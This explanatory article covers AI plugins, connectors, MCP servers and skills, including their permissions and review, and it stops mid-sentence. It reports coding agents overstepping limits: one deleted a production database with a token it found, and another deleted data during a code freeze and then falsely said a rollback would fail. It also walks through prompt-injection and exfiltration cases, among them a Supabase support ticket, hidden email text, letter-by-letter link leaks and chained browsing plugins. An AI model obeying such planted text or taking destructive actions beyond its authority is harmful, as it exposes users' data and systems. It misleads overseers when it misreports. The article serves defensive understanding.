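# Plugins and connectors for AI systems: what they can reach, and how they are permissioned and reviewed

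## What are plugins and connectors, and how do they differ from tool calling?

Plugins and connectors are add-ons that let an AI system do more than write text. With them, an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude can search a person's email, query a company database, run a program or open a ticket in a bug tracker. Browsers and office programs have had add-ons for decades, but with AI systems it is usually the language model, rather than a person clicking a button, that decides when to use the add-on and what to send it. The general term for these add-ons is "extension".

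Tool calling, connectors and plugins are often treated as synonyms. Tool calling is the mechanism by which a model requests an action. A connector provides access to an outside service, along with the authority to use someone's account there. A plugin is a package that a person or an administrator installs, and a catalogue's operator may review it before listing it. The distinction matters for security because different parties can refuse each one: the application can refuse a call, the account holder a connection, and an administrator a package.

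### From text to tool calls

A language model on its own only produces text. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), the post that launched the first widely known system of this kind, notes that the text may contain useful instructions, but another process, often the user, has to follow them. Granados (2026), writing for the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body that looks after several of the standards covered below, describes the usual pattern, in which the model suggests a list of steps and the person opens the calendar, finds the document and sends the email. The model cannot see what happens along the way, so it guesses, and a wrong guess can misdirect the work for hours.

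Tool calling removes the person from that loop. The application that runs the model (the host) gives it a list of functions and a description of each. When a function looks useful, the model writes a tool call, a structured request that names the function and its arguments. The host runs the function and adds the output to the model's context, the text the model works from as it writes. The model itself still only produces text, and the host, which runs the functions, can reject any request.

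Tool calling does not require an outside party. A developer can write a function that returns the current time and put it in the same program that runs the model, with no account, installation or third-party code. Conversely, ordinary application code can call an outside server's tools without involving a model, as AI Engineer, a site for AI developers, points out.

### Connectors, skills and plugins

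A connector is a live link between a host and an outside service. It usually consists of an MCP server and permission to use an account. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is an open standard that hosts use to discover and call tools offered by outside programs, which are called MCP servers. The permission is normally an access token, a credential that lets software act on an account without the password. Scopes limit what the token permits. For example, one scope may cover reading mail and another sending it. Granting only the access that a task needs is called least privilege.

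Vendors use different words for the same thing. Anthropic describes its Connectors Directory for Claude as a catalogue of MCP servers. OpenAI uses the word "app". According to its current help page, *Plugins in ChatGPT*, an app lets ChatGPT look up information or take supported actions in a service such as Slack or Google Drive.

A skill adds know-how through a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that a model loads when a task calls for it. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how this loading works. At startup, the host puts only the name and description of each installed skill into the context. If the model judges that a skill fits the request, it reads the full instructions from a file called SKILL.md, and it opens other files only when those instructions point to them. The model runs scripts without reading their source code, so only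 the output enters the context.

The same analysis includes a sample skill for handling PDF files. Its instructions are to run a bundled script, `extract.py`, and to download the PDF first if it is on the network. A skill like this grants no account permissions of its own, but it can direct the model to use any files, network access and connected accounts the host already provides.

A plugin is the package around these parts. Kirschner (2026), in *From Skills and Tools to Portable Agent Plugins*, uses the example of a deployment assistant, which helps engineers release new versions of their software. In outline, the package looks like this:

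```
deployment-assistant/
├── plugin.json            name and format version
├── skills/                when to deploy, what to check, how to roll back
├── mcp.json               how to reach the deployment platform's MCP server
└── com.example.client/    extras that only one host understands
```

The package includes the server's address but not the authority to use anyone's account there. In OpenAI's ChatGPT, installing a plugin may start a sign-in, but the user must still complete it, and installation cannot bypass the permissions set by the service or the workspace. A user who installs a plugin but declines the sign-in has accepted its instructions without giving it access to an account. Administrators have separate settings for the plugin and the apps inside it. If they disable an app, the plugin may stay installed and its skills may keep working.

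Some plugins contain only skills and connect to nothing. A connector can be added to a host without going through a public catalogue. According to OpenAI's *Package your plugin*, a developer can register a custom MCP server in ChatGPT by entering its address and accepting a risk warning.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a person has connected a note-taking service to an assistant and types "find my notes about the launch". The company that provides the service runs the MCP server. The messages below follow the format in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the tools chapter of the current specification, but omit the version and identity data that every real request includes.

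The host first has to learn what the server offers. It runs a small component, a client, for each server, and the client sends a request named `tools/list`. The server replies with one or more definitions:

```json
{
  "name": "search_notes",
  "description": "Search the user's notes. Use when the user asks about something they wrote down.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "query": { "type": "string" } },
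    "required": ["query"]
  }
}
```

The server's operator controls all the text in the tool list. The operator may also vary the list according to the credentials sent with the request, so that an account with a read-only scope gets `search_notes` but no tool for deleting notes. The list can also change over time, and when it does, a server that has declared support for change notices should send one to hosts that subscribe.

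Next, the host adds the tool definitions to the model's context. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* describes a host that combines the tools from all connected servers into a single registry for the model or, when there are many servers, loads tools as needed. Two servers may each offer a tool called `search`, so the host should also have a way to tell them apart, such as a prefix.

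The model uses a tool's `description` field, known as the tool description, to decide whether the tool is relevant. A third party writes this description, not the host or the user. Since May 2026, ChatGPT has also used a server's general instructions on how to use its tools together, according to OpenAI's *Plugin UI changelog*. Hiding commands to the model in a tool description is called tool poisoning.

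Now the model writes the call. MCP's designers describe tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them on its own reading of the conversation. The host turns the model's choice into a protocol message:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "search_notes",
    "arguments": { "query": "launch" }
  }
}
```

The model set `query` to "launch", but it could have copied in three paragraphs of the conversation, because the schema above requires only a string. Whatever is in that field goes to the notes company, so the specification advises hosts to show users the inputs before sending them.

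The call is only a proposal until the host sends it. The host can first check the arguments against the schema, consult the user's or administrator's settings, and ask the user to approve. It may also consider the tool's annotations, which are labels such as "read-only" or "destructive" that the server declares about its own tools. The specification requires hosts to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. It only recommends, with "should" rather than "must", that a human always be able to deny a call and that hosts ask for confirmation before sensitive operations. Two hosts can therefore follow the same protocol even if one asks before every call and the other hardly ever does.

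If the host allows the call, it sends the message to the server. The access token travels with the web request, separately from the arguments that the model wrote. The server uses the token to determine whose notes it may search, runs the search and prepares a reply. The specification requires servers to validate inputs, enforce access controls, limit the rate of calls and sanitize outputs, but the server's operator controls this step, and the host cannot inspect a remote server to confirm that it complies. Li and colleagues note that the tool's definition limits what a host may request but does not cover the files and network addresses that the server uses while answering.

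A server can also respond with a request for user input before it continues. In the announcement of the protocol's July 2026 revision (Model Context Protocol, 2026), a manager at the database company Supabase welcomes this feature as a way to confirm a query that would delete data. This prompt comes from the service and is separate from any approval the host requests.

Last, the result returns to the context. It might contain the text of three matching notes and a flag showing that no error occurred. If the call failed, the host should pass on the error so the model can correct the arguments and try again. The Model Context Protocol specification also recommends that hosts validate results before the model receives them. The model then writes its answer or makes another call. One of the notes might contain text the user didn't write, such as a pasted email or a page that a colleague shared.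 An indirect prompt injection occurs if that text contains instructions and the model follows them as though the user had given them.

### Local and remote servers

The notes server in this example is remote, meaning that it runs on the company's machines and the host reaches it over the web. A local server runs on the user's own computer, where the host starts it as an ordinary process and exchanges messages with it directly. The Model Context Protocol documentation gives a file-system server as a typical local example and the server of Sentry, a service that tracks software errors, as a remote one. The messages have the same format either way, so the model may not be able to tell which kind it is using.

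Local and remote servers carry different risks. A local server runs with the user's privileges unless the host confines it to a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, programs and network addresses the code can reach. MCP does not require a sandbox. A remote server has no direct access to the user's machine, but it receives every argument the model sends, and its operator can replace its code without anything changing on the user's side. OpenAI lets plugins include local servers only in the desktop version of ChatGPT, and developers who want to be listed in its public directory must make the server available at a public web address.

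### How the word "plugin" changed its meaning

OpenAI launched ChatGPT plugins on March 23, 2023. Twelve companies, including Expedia, Slack and Wolfram, had built the first ones, and OpenAI hosted a web browser and a code interpreter as plugins. A plugin at that time was a web service with two documents attached. One described the service's programming interface in a standard format called OpenAPI. The other, a short file called a manifest, gave the plugin's name, contact details and login method, along with one description for people and another for the model.

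A plugin call already followed much the same steps as it does today. For *Exploring ChatGPT App Ecosystem*, Yan, Ren and colleagues (2024) built a test plugin and recorded the traffic. In their example, a user asks about the weather in New York. ChatGPT picks the relevant plugin, sends its server a request with the place and date, and turns the returned data into a sentence. They counted 1,038 plugins in the store, more than half of them in five categories, including research, business and developer tools.

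OpenAI closed the store in 2024, blocking new plugin conversations from March 19 and ending existing ones on April 9, according to a notice on its developer forum, *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*. Li and colleagues attribute the low uptake to the programming skill needed to write plugins and to a format that could not express multi-step procedures. OpenAI directed developers to custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions and actions. It is now phasing those out too, and ended the creation of new ones in affected Enterprise workspaces on October 26, 2026.

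Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024 to reduce the number of integrations needed between AI applications and outside services. If every application needs its own integration with every service, *M* applications and *N* services require up to *M* × *N* integrations. With a shared protocol, each application implements the client side once and each service builds one server, for a total of *M* + *N* implementations. For six applications and fifty services, the total falls from 300 to 56. OpenAI adopted the protocol in 2025 and used it as the basis for apps in ChatGPT, which it presented at its developer conference that autumn. It opened the app directory to outside submissions on December 17 (OpenAI, *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT*, 2025).

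Anthropic introduced Skills in October 2025 and published the format as an open standard in December. In *Agent Skills*, the developer Willison (2025) called the specification "deliciously tiny", readable in a few minutes, but also "quite heavily under-specified". This lack of detail has turned out to matter for security, as the comparison below shows.

OpenAI brought back the word "plugin" on March 26, 2026, when it launched plugins for Codex, its coding agent. Neowin, a technology news site, described them as installable units that bundle skills, MCP settings and app integrations. At first they worked only in Codex. *What Happened to ChatGPT Plugins?* (Timms, 2026) reports that OpenAI replaced the ChatGPT app directory with a plugin directory on July 9. Timms's company sells an integration of this kind and had to follow each name change. Alpic, another vendor, describes the new directory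 as a combination of the ChatGPT apps directory and the Codex plugins. Developers now publish a public plugin once, and it appears in both ChatGPT and Codex.

A month later the package format itself became a shared standard. GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026) lists AWS, Anysphere, Microsoft, OpenAI and Vercel as co-publishers of the standard on August 6, with Google joining as a maintainer the same day. Anthropic is not listed, although OpenAI's software also accepts plugins with manifests in Claude's format.

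A ChatGPT plugin in 2023 was a single outside service that the model could call, close to what people now call a connector or an app. A plugin in 2026 is a bundle that may hold several connectors, or none. Studies of "ChatGPT plugins" from 2023 and 2024 are therefore evidence about connectors, but have little bearing on the written instructions and scripts that a current plugin can include.

### What the standards fix and what each host decides

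Li and colleagues compare the original ChatGPT plugins, MCP and Agent Skills on nine dimensions. They used published specifications and vendors' documentation and did not test products. The table shows the dimensions most relevant to permissions and review.

| | ChatGPT plugins (2023–24) | MCP | Agent Skills | What settles it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared capabilities | The manifest lists every operation, and the model can reach no others | The server lists its tools, but not the files or addresses it uses itself | Name and description; an optional list of allowed tools that hosts may ignore | The standard |
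| How long consent lasts | One conversation | From installation onward; the host decides whether to ask again before a call | From installation onward, across sessions and through later changes to the skill | The standard |
| Where code runs | On the provider's servers | On the provider's servers or the user's computer | In a managed environment or on the user's computer | The host or deployment; for the old plugins, the design itself |
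| Mandatory review before publication | Yes | No | No, in the major community marketplaces | Whoever runs the directory |

In the first two rows, the trend is toward looser control. A 2023 plugin could do only what its manifest declared. A skill's instructions can direct the model to do anything the host permits, even if the skill's description doesn't mention it. Consent applies to the skill's name rather than to a particular version of its text, so the old approval still holds if the author rewrites the instructions after installation. Security writers use the term "silent drift" for a change in what an extension does while its name stays the same.

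The deployment determines where code runs, how well the host isolates it and how much it can reach. The same SKILL.md file runs in a sandbox on Anthropic's cloud interface, but in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, it runs with the user's full privileges unless the user turns on isolation. A skill's author can list the tools the skill is allowed to use. Claude Code takes that list into account when it authorizes tool use, but Anthropic's kit for building agents does not read it. Someone reviewing the file before installation therefore cannot tell from the file alone whether the limit will hold.

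Li and colleagues probably rate the old plugins too highly in this comparison. They give plugins full marks for how they conveyed instructions because, they say, an author could give the model directions only through a typed schema, and they mark MCP down because its tool descriptions are prose that the model reads. Yet the 2023 manifest had a similar prose field, `description_for_model`, and OpenAI placed the documentation of enabled plugins in the model's context. OpenAI's own testers also found that plugins released without safeguards could carry out sophisticated prompt injection. Timms, by contrast, remembers that plugins "ran with broad access once installed". The two accounts are partly compatible, since the manifest restricted which operations existed, while Timms is referring to the absence of today's settings for approving individual actions.

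The row on review needs a similar qualification. MCP itself has no review process, and anyone can install a server straight from a code repository. A company that runs a directory can still require its own review, and OpenAI does so for apps from outside developers, as VentureBeat reported when submissions opened. Whether anyone has reviewed an MCP server therefore depends on where the user found it.

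Agent Plugins 1.0 keeps this division of labour. According to Kirschner, the format covers the manifest, the fixed locations of the parts and some rules for validating them. It doesn't cover permissions, approval prompts, sandboxing, publisher identity, signatures or updates, which are mostly left to each host. The same plugin can therefore have quite different powers in different hosts, so any claim that "MCP servers" or "skills" are safe or unsafe is incomplete unless it specifies the host and its settings.

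### How widely people use them

In July 2026, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) project reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits, the libraries programmers use to build clients and servers. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), published the same day, puts the figure at more than 400 million, four times the level at the start of the year. These numbers show how fast developers have taken up the protocol, but they are a poor guide to how many people use it, since automated build systems may download the same library each time they run. The July version of the protocol is still current, and the next should follow on March 30, 2027, according to the project's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026).

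Figures closer to actual use are scarcer. Anthropic's directory listed over 950 MCP servers in July, and the company reports that millions of people use them every day. When OpenAI opened its app directory to outside developers in December 2025, ChatGPT had more than 800 million users, but that figure counts everyone who could have found an app there, not just those who connected one. Honeycomb, which makes monitoring software, reports that agents now make nearly 20% of the interactive queries its service handles each month.

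Skills have spread fastest by count. Li and colleagues found several dozen agent products that support the format, and community marketplaces hold hundreds of thousands of skill packages. The original ChatGPT store, which required review, held about a thousand plugins shortly before it closed, and Claude's directory is of similar size today. The largest collections of extensions have the fewest requirements for publishing. A single text file with a name and a description is enough to publish a skill, and the major community marketplaces require no security review before publication.

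## What do web browsing, code execution and database access each let an AI system reach?

Web browsing, code execution and database access are among the most powerful abilities that extensions add. They differ in what they can read, change and send, and in whose authority they use. The table describes each one as it works when no special restrictions are in place.

| Ability | Can read | Can change | Can send out | Authority |
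|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser, logged out | Public pages | Little beyond public forms | Anything in the model's context, through a form or a page address | None of the user's accounts |
| Browser, logged in | Whatever the user's accounts show | Bookings, posts, settings | The same, plus messages from those accounts | The user's logged-in sessions |
| Code in a hosted sandbox | Files that the user or host puts there | Those files and the installed packages | Whatever the sandbox's network rules allow | The host's |
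| Code on the user's machine | Any file the user can open, including saved credentials | The same files, and any service those credentials open | Anything, unless a sandbox or firewall blocks it | The user's operating-system account |
| Database connection | Tables and rows open to its role | The same, if the role can write | Query results to the model, and new entries that other people may see | The database role, which may have wider access than the user |

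### Web browsing

An agent using a logged-out browser can reach only public pages. If the browser is logged in to the user's accounts, the agent can also open their mail, bank account and internal work pages, and websites generally can't distinguish its clicks from the user's. Even without an attacker, an agent that misreads a date can book the wrong flight with the user's saved card.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a design guide discussed below, recommends different limits for two kinds of agent. An agent researching on the open web gets a sandboxed browser with no saved sessions. A travel assistant that needs the user's private details must ask for confirmation before it makes a reservation or pays a deposit.

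Even reading a web page sends data out, because the browser sends the page's full address to the website, and websites commonly log these addresses. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that an attacker who gets a model to add a user's email address to the end of a web address can read the email address in the log. The user may not notice, because loading an image or previewing a link makes the same kind of request. Data can also leak by accident, for instance when an agent types a client's name into an outside site's search box.

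Anthropic designed Claude's page-fetching tool to prevent this. *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* (Willison, 2026) reports that the tool could open only exact addresses that the user had entered or that Claude's search tool had returned. *The Read-Only Lie* (dyb) describes a way around this restriction, which the researcher Ayush Paul published on July 9, 2026. In his demonstration, Paul used a website for a fake coffee shop to trick Claude into spelling out the user's name, employer and hometown by following links, one letter at a time. The tool could only request pages, not submit anything, but each request gave the site another letter. Anthropic confirmed the problem and stopped the tool from following links on outside pages.

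Before an agent in ChatGPT fetches a page automatically, ChatGPT checks whether an independent web crawler, which has no access to conversations, has already recorded the exact address. If it hasn't, ChatGPT tells the agent to try another site or shows the user a warning. OpenAI uses this check instead of a list of trusted sites, noting that many trusted sites redirect visitors elsewhere and that strict lists cause so many warnings that people learn to click through them. The same check applies to page visits in OpenAI's Atlas browser and to searches in Deep Research.

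An address that was public before the conversation is unlikely to contain the user's secrets, but the order in which an agent opens public addresses can still carry information. In principle, an attacker could publish 26 pages, one per letter, wait for the crawler to record them, and then use Paul's method. It is therefore safer to keep private data away from the browsing agent as well. When Anthropic released its fetch tool to developers in September 2025, it similarly recommended using the tool only in trusted environments or with non-sensitive data (Willison, 2025, *Claude API*).

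### Code execution

Code execution is the broadest of the three abilities because a program can do anything that its operating-system account and network connection allow. It can open files, install third-party packages and call other services. It can also do much of what a browser or database connector does, even if the user has installed neither.

Code in a hosted sandbox runs on a provider's machines, typically with copies of the user's files, so a mistaken delete command leaves the originals intact. The sandbox's network rules determine what data can leave it. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* describes an attack on Claude's hosted sandbox in which planted instructions cause the model to save a past chat to a file and upload it through Anthropic's Files API. A rule that blocked every destination except Anthropic's servers would not stop this attack.

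Code running on the user's own machine with the user's privileges can read saved passwords and access tokens as well as documents. Claude Code and some other AI agents leave isolation off by default. Sophos, a security company, cites OpenClaw, an agent that can run each session's tool calls in a separate container if the user turns this on. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the container is not a perfect boundary.

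A plugin's code may also run on its developer's server, where neither kind of sandbox applies. ChatGPT isolates the parts of a plugin that appear on screen, but OpenAI's *Security & Privacy* notes that only the developer's hosting environment limits the server's network access.

A 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services is one example of damage without an attacker. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) summarises a press report that an internal AI coding agent, while troubleshooting, deleted and recreated part of a production environment, the live system customers use. The outage lasted about 13 hours and affected the company's cost-analysis systems. The paper also cites a user who left Claude Code unattended for about 40 minutes and reported that it had deleted large parts of a Windows system drive. In September 2026, TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*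 covered an allegation that Claude Code had deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds.

Halamish and Tokarev, who work for the data-security company Cyera, collected 7,246 public reports of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026 and found 188 in which an AI system harmed an organization with no outside attacker involved. They also counted 65 cases of deleted data or code. These numbers can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody knows how many agent sessions ended without harm. The counts are also hard to reconcile, because the three main categories add up to 218 rather than 188. One category includes robotaxi breakdowns, which have little to do with extensions.

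Code execution is best limited by a sandbox that restricts access to both files and network addresses, with credentials kept outside it. Sophos describes one such tool, nono, which uses the operating system's kernel to block sensitive paths and keeps credentials out of the agent's memory. The model cannot override these restrictions.

### Database access

A database connector can offer a general query tool, a set of fixed operations, or both:

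```
execute_sql(query)            runs any statement the model writes
get_order_status(order_id)    runs one prepared lookup
```

`execute_sql` lets the model answer questions the developer never planned for, but it also lets the model write a statement that empties a table. The model may give `get_order_status` the wrong order number, but it can't use that tool to delete data if the server checks its inputs properly.

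The database also has its own permissions. Each connection uses a role, an account inside the database with rights to read or write particular tables. Row-level security can also filter individual rows, so that a query under a customer's login returns only that customer's orders. The database applies these rules to any query the model writes, but only if the connector uses a role that is subject to them.

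Supabase, which hosts databases for app developers, lets users restrict its MCP server. In read-only mode, the server runs queries as a database user that cannot write, and turns off other tools that make changes. Users can also limit the server to one project or disable groups of tools.

#### Accidental deletion

One of the best-documented deletions of production data happened at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Both PocketOS and its hosting company, Railway, published accounts. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* dates the incident to April 24, 2026.

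In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS founder Crane writes that the agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume, using an access token it found in an unrelated file to send the deletion request to Railway. Within nine seconds, this deleted the production database on that volume and the backups stored with it.

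The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding newer reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data, according to the technology news site Tom's Hardware. In Railway's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the customer got everything back. But a month later, Halamish and Tokarev still described some of the data as permanently lost.

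Crane had created the token to manage domain names and did not know that it could also delete volumes. He complains that Railway offered no way to limit tokens. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but acknowledges that the setup process did not make the choice obvious. Railway's website already gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, while its programming interface deleted immediately. The company has since added the 48-hour delay to the programming interface. Such a delay suits accidental deletions because it works even when the request comes with a valid token.

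By Crane's account, the agent deleted PocketOS's database by running a command, with a credential from the disk, that removed the storage underneath it. The agent did not use a database connector, so a read-only database role would have made no difference. An agent that can run code may also find a token and bypass Railway's own MCP server. Abdelwahab therefore goes too far in arguing that the server is safe because an agent limited to its fixed set of tools cannot "go rogue".

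Other cases involve confusion between test and production systems. In July 2025, an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted records on more than 1,200 executives during a code freeze, a period when nobody was supposed to change the live system. According to Fortune (2025), the agent told the user that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data. Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from production ones. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* on a Russian security news site, reports that a year later Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one, and that backups restored only part of the data.

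The agent's false statement about the rollback is a reason to be careful with agents' explanations of their own actions. Crane quotes a long "confession" in which the PocketOS agent lists the rules it broke. Models write such explanations when asked, so the confession is weaker evidence of what happened than the token, the command and the server's records.

#### The Supabase support ticket

In mid-2025, the security company General Analysis demonstrated how a database connector could leak private data (Willison, 2025, *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*). In the demonstration, a developer asks Cursor to list the latest support tickets through Supabase's MCP server. One ticket, written by an attacker, contains instructions for the model. The model follows them, reads a private table and copies its contents into the ticket, where the attacker can see them.

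The developer's request was harmless and the database had row-level security, but the connector used a role called `service_role`, which is exempt from the row rules. Supabase's reply, *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), says that MCP does not bypass row-level security, but acknowledges that the server in this demonstration had higher privileges. Both statements are accurate because the rules were in force but did not apply to that role.

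Supabase knew of no customer who had suffered a leak through MCP at the time. It had tried adding warnings to query results against following commands in the data, and had experimented with other models to detect dangerous content. These measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it. The company now advises developers never to connect agents directly to production data and to use test databases or anonymized copies instead.

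Read-only mode would have blocked the route in this demonstration, since the model needed to write to the ticket. The model could still read the private table, and the data could leave through another connector, such as a browser. Row-level rules limit how much data can leak, and a read-only role protects against deletion.

### Why combinations matter more than single tools

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, sets out three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an AI system:

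- The system can access private data.
- It processes untrusted content, meaning text or images that an attacker could control.
- It can communicate with the outside world in a way that could carry the data out.

These conditions matter because models can't reliably tell the user's instructions from instructions in the content they read. If any condition is missing, the attacker has no way to give the model instructions, nothing to steal, or no way to receive the stolen data.

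As early as May 2023, two ordinary plugins were enough to let ChatGPT read untrusted web content, access private data and send that data out. Willison (2023) reported a demonstration in which the security researcher Johann Rehberger had ChatGPT open a web page with a browsing plugin called WebPilot. Instructions on the page caused ChatGPT to fetch the user's latest email through another plugin, Zapier, and then use WebPilot to send out a summary of it as part of a web address. The attack did not rely on a bug in either plugin.

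Willison argues that MCP increases the risk because it encourages people to combine tools from different sources. A vendor can block a route for data to leave its own product, but it cannot control what else users install. A single connector can also meet all three conditions. GitHub's MCP server could read public bug reports written by strangers, open private code repositories and publish code changes. The Supabase server in the support-ticket demonstration also met all three.

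Meta built on Willison's conditions for its Rule of Two, published in October 2025. It says that an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, a person must approve the agent's actions, or the developer must use another reliable check. The Rule of Two covers more than data theft, since B includes access to sensitive systems and C includes making changes. For example, an agent that followed an injected instruction to delete a customer's account would be acting on untrusted input (A), using a sensitive system (B) and making a change (C), even if no data left the company.

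The properties may change during a session. In Meta's example, an agent first researches a topic on the open web without access to private data, then loses the ability to communicate externally before gaining access to internal systems. External communication must then stay off, because the agent may have read hostile text and restoring the connection would give an attacker everything needed to take the data.

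#### An example with four connectors

Suppose an assistant can use any combination of these connectors:

| Connector | A: untrusted input | B: private data | C: can change or send |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged-out page reader that can open any address | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mailbox with read-only access | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sales database with read-only access, containing only staff entries | No | Yes | No |
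| Chat tool that can post to a channel shared with customers | No | No | Yes |

No single connector has all three properties: access to private data, exposure to outside text, and a way to send data out. Three of the six possible pairs have all three and are therefore dangerous: page reader and mailbox, page reader and database, and mailbox and chat tool. The other pairs each lack one property. The page reader and chat tool have no private data, the mailbox and database can't send data out, and the database and chat tool receive no outside text. Any set of three or four connectors has all three properties.

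These labels depend on the settings and the data. If the page reader had no way to send data out, the mailbox and chat tool would be the only dangerous pair. If the mailbox could send as well as read, it would be dangerous by itself. If the sales database included comments typed by customers, it would gain property A, and the database and chat tool would become a dangerous pair.

Browsing and code execution are particularly powerful together, because the system can carry out instructions it finds on a web page. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* describes a test in which Rehberger asked Claude Code to summarise a web page. In up to 80% of his tries, the agent ran code that an attacker could have supplied. Anthropic told him the behaviour was working as designed.

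Meta acknowledges that the Rule of Two does not protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges. The PocketOS agent had access to a sensitive system and could change it, but nothing in Crane's account suggests that it had read hostile text. The agent could therefore have complied with the rule and still deleted the database.

### Does the risk rise from 9% to 92%?

Pynt (2025), which sells security software for programming interfaces, claims that the risk rises from 9% with one MCP server to more than 50% with three and 92% with ten. VentureBeat reported the last figure as "a 92% probability of exploitation", but Pynt's method does not measure the probability of an attack.

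Pynt examined 281 popular MCP setups from public documentation and open-source agent frameworks. It found that 72% exposed at least one sensitive capability, a category that ranges from basic file operations to cloud services. Another finding was that 13% accepted input from untrusted sources, such as email or web pages. Pynt labels the 9% that did both "high risk". Yosef's *Quantifying Risk Exposure Across 281 MCPs* uses the same label for combinations of servers.

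If each server had an independent 9% chance of being high-risk, the chance that at least one of ten was high-risk would be 1 − 0.91¹⁰, or about 61%. To reach its figure of 92%, Pynt must also count combinations in which one server accepts untrusted input and another has the sensitive capability. Pynt did not disclose its formula, according to *MCP Poses Security Risks*, a summary published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, but a simple model reproduces the numbers.

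Suppose someone picks *n* servers at random, and the set counts as high-risk if it includes both properties, whether on one server or on different ones. The probability is then:

P(*n*) = 1 − *a*ⁿ − *b*ⁿ + *c*ⁿ

Here *a* is the share of servers that accept no untrusted input, *b* is the share with no sensitive capability, and *c* is the share that have neither untrusted input nor a sensitive capability. The formula adds *c* back because *a* and *b* both include those servers, so subtracting *a* and *b* removes them twice.

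On a plain reading of Pynt's findings, the 72% and the 13% both include the 9% of servers with both properties. Then *a* = 0.87, *b* = 0.28 and *c* = 0.24, and the result for ten servers is 75%. The calculation matches the published figures only if the three groups are separate, so that 72% of servers have only a sensitive capability, 13% only accept untrusted input, 9% have both properties and 6% have neither. In that case, *a* = 0.78, *b* = 0.19 and *c* = 0.06.

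| Servers | Independent 9% risks | Random sets, overlapping groups | Random sets, separate groups | Pynt's claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 17% | 22% | 36% | 36% |
| 3 | 25% | 33% | 52% | 52% |
| 5 | 38% | 50% | 71% | Over 70% |
| 10 | 61% | 75% | 92% | 92% |

The close match suggests that Pynt used the model with separate groups. If so, it either described its findings inaccurately or counted the 9% twice. If it counted them twice, the risk would still rise with each added server, but more slowly than Pynt claims.

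Even a corrected curve would give only the chance that a randomly chosen set has a risky combination of properties. For an attack to succeed, someone must also plant the text, the model must follow it and the host must allow the resulting call. Pynt found working examples, including a crafted email that led an agent to run code, but they do not show how often attacks happen or succeed.

People also choose connectors to suit their work rather than at random. Someone who adds ten connectors for office work will probably include email or chat, while a developer might install several that read from internal systems only. Under Pynt's definition, a single mailbox connector that can both read and send email would be high-risk, but ten connectors that accept no untrusted input would not be.

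## How can outside text turn a connected assistant against its user?

A connected assistant reads a lot of text that its user did not write, including emails, web pages, database records and the descriptions of its own tools. An attacker can plant instructions in that text, a technique called indirect prompt injection. The attacker needs only a way to get words into the model's context, not the user's password or a flaw in the host's code.

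### Why models confuse data with instructions

A model chooses each action on the basis of everything in its context. Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *COPEX*, a security benchmark for MCP, write the context in roughly this form:

c = (h, p, S, R)

Here *h* is the host's fixed instructions, *p* is the user's request, *S* is the set of tool definitions, and *R* contains the results of tool calls so far. The model draws its next action from a probability distribution that depends on all four. The user writes only *p*. Server operators write *S*, and *R* can include text from anyone who can email the user or edit a web page.

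Hosts do label these parts, and developers train models to prioritize instructions from the host and the user over anything in a tool result. This ranking is called the instruction hierarchy. Training doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it, so text in *R* can still influence the next action. Databases once had a similar problem, when attackers typed commands into web forms and the database ran them. Programmers fixed it by sending the command and the user's input separately, so that the database never treats the input as a command. A language model has no such separation between instructions and data, although some system designs try to enforce it outside the model.

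Training a model to ignore every instruction in retrieved text would make it much less useful, because people ask assistants to follow a recipe on a web page or do what a manager asks in an email. The model has to judge which instructions serve the user's request, and an attacker can word a malicious instruction so that it appears to serve that request.

### Three routes for an attack

The attacker's simplest route is to put text in content that a connector will retrieve for the assistant, as in the Supabase support ticket. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* describes an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent that hid commands in an email, using white text on a white background or tiny type. The commands typically had the agent add private data to a web address. OpenAI responded by restricting ChatGPT to opening addresses exactly as provided, but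 the researcher later found a way around that.

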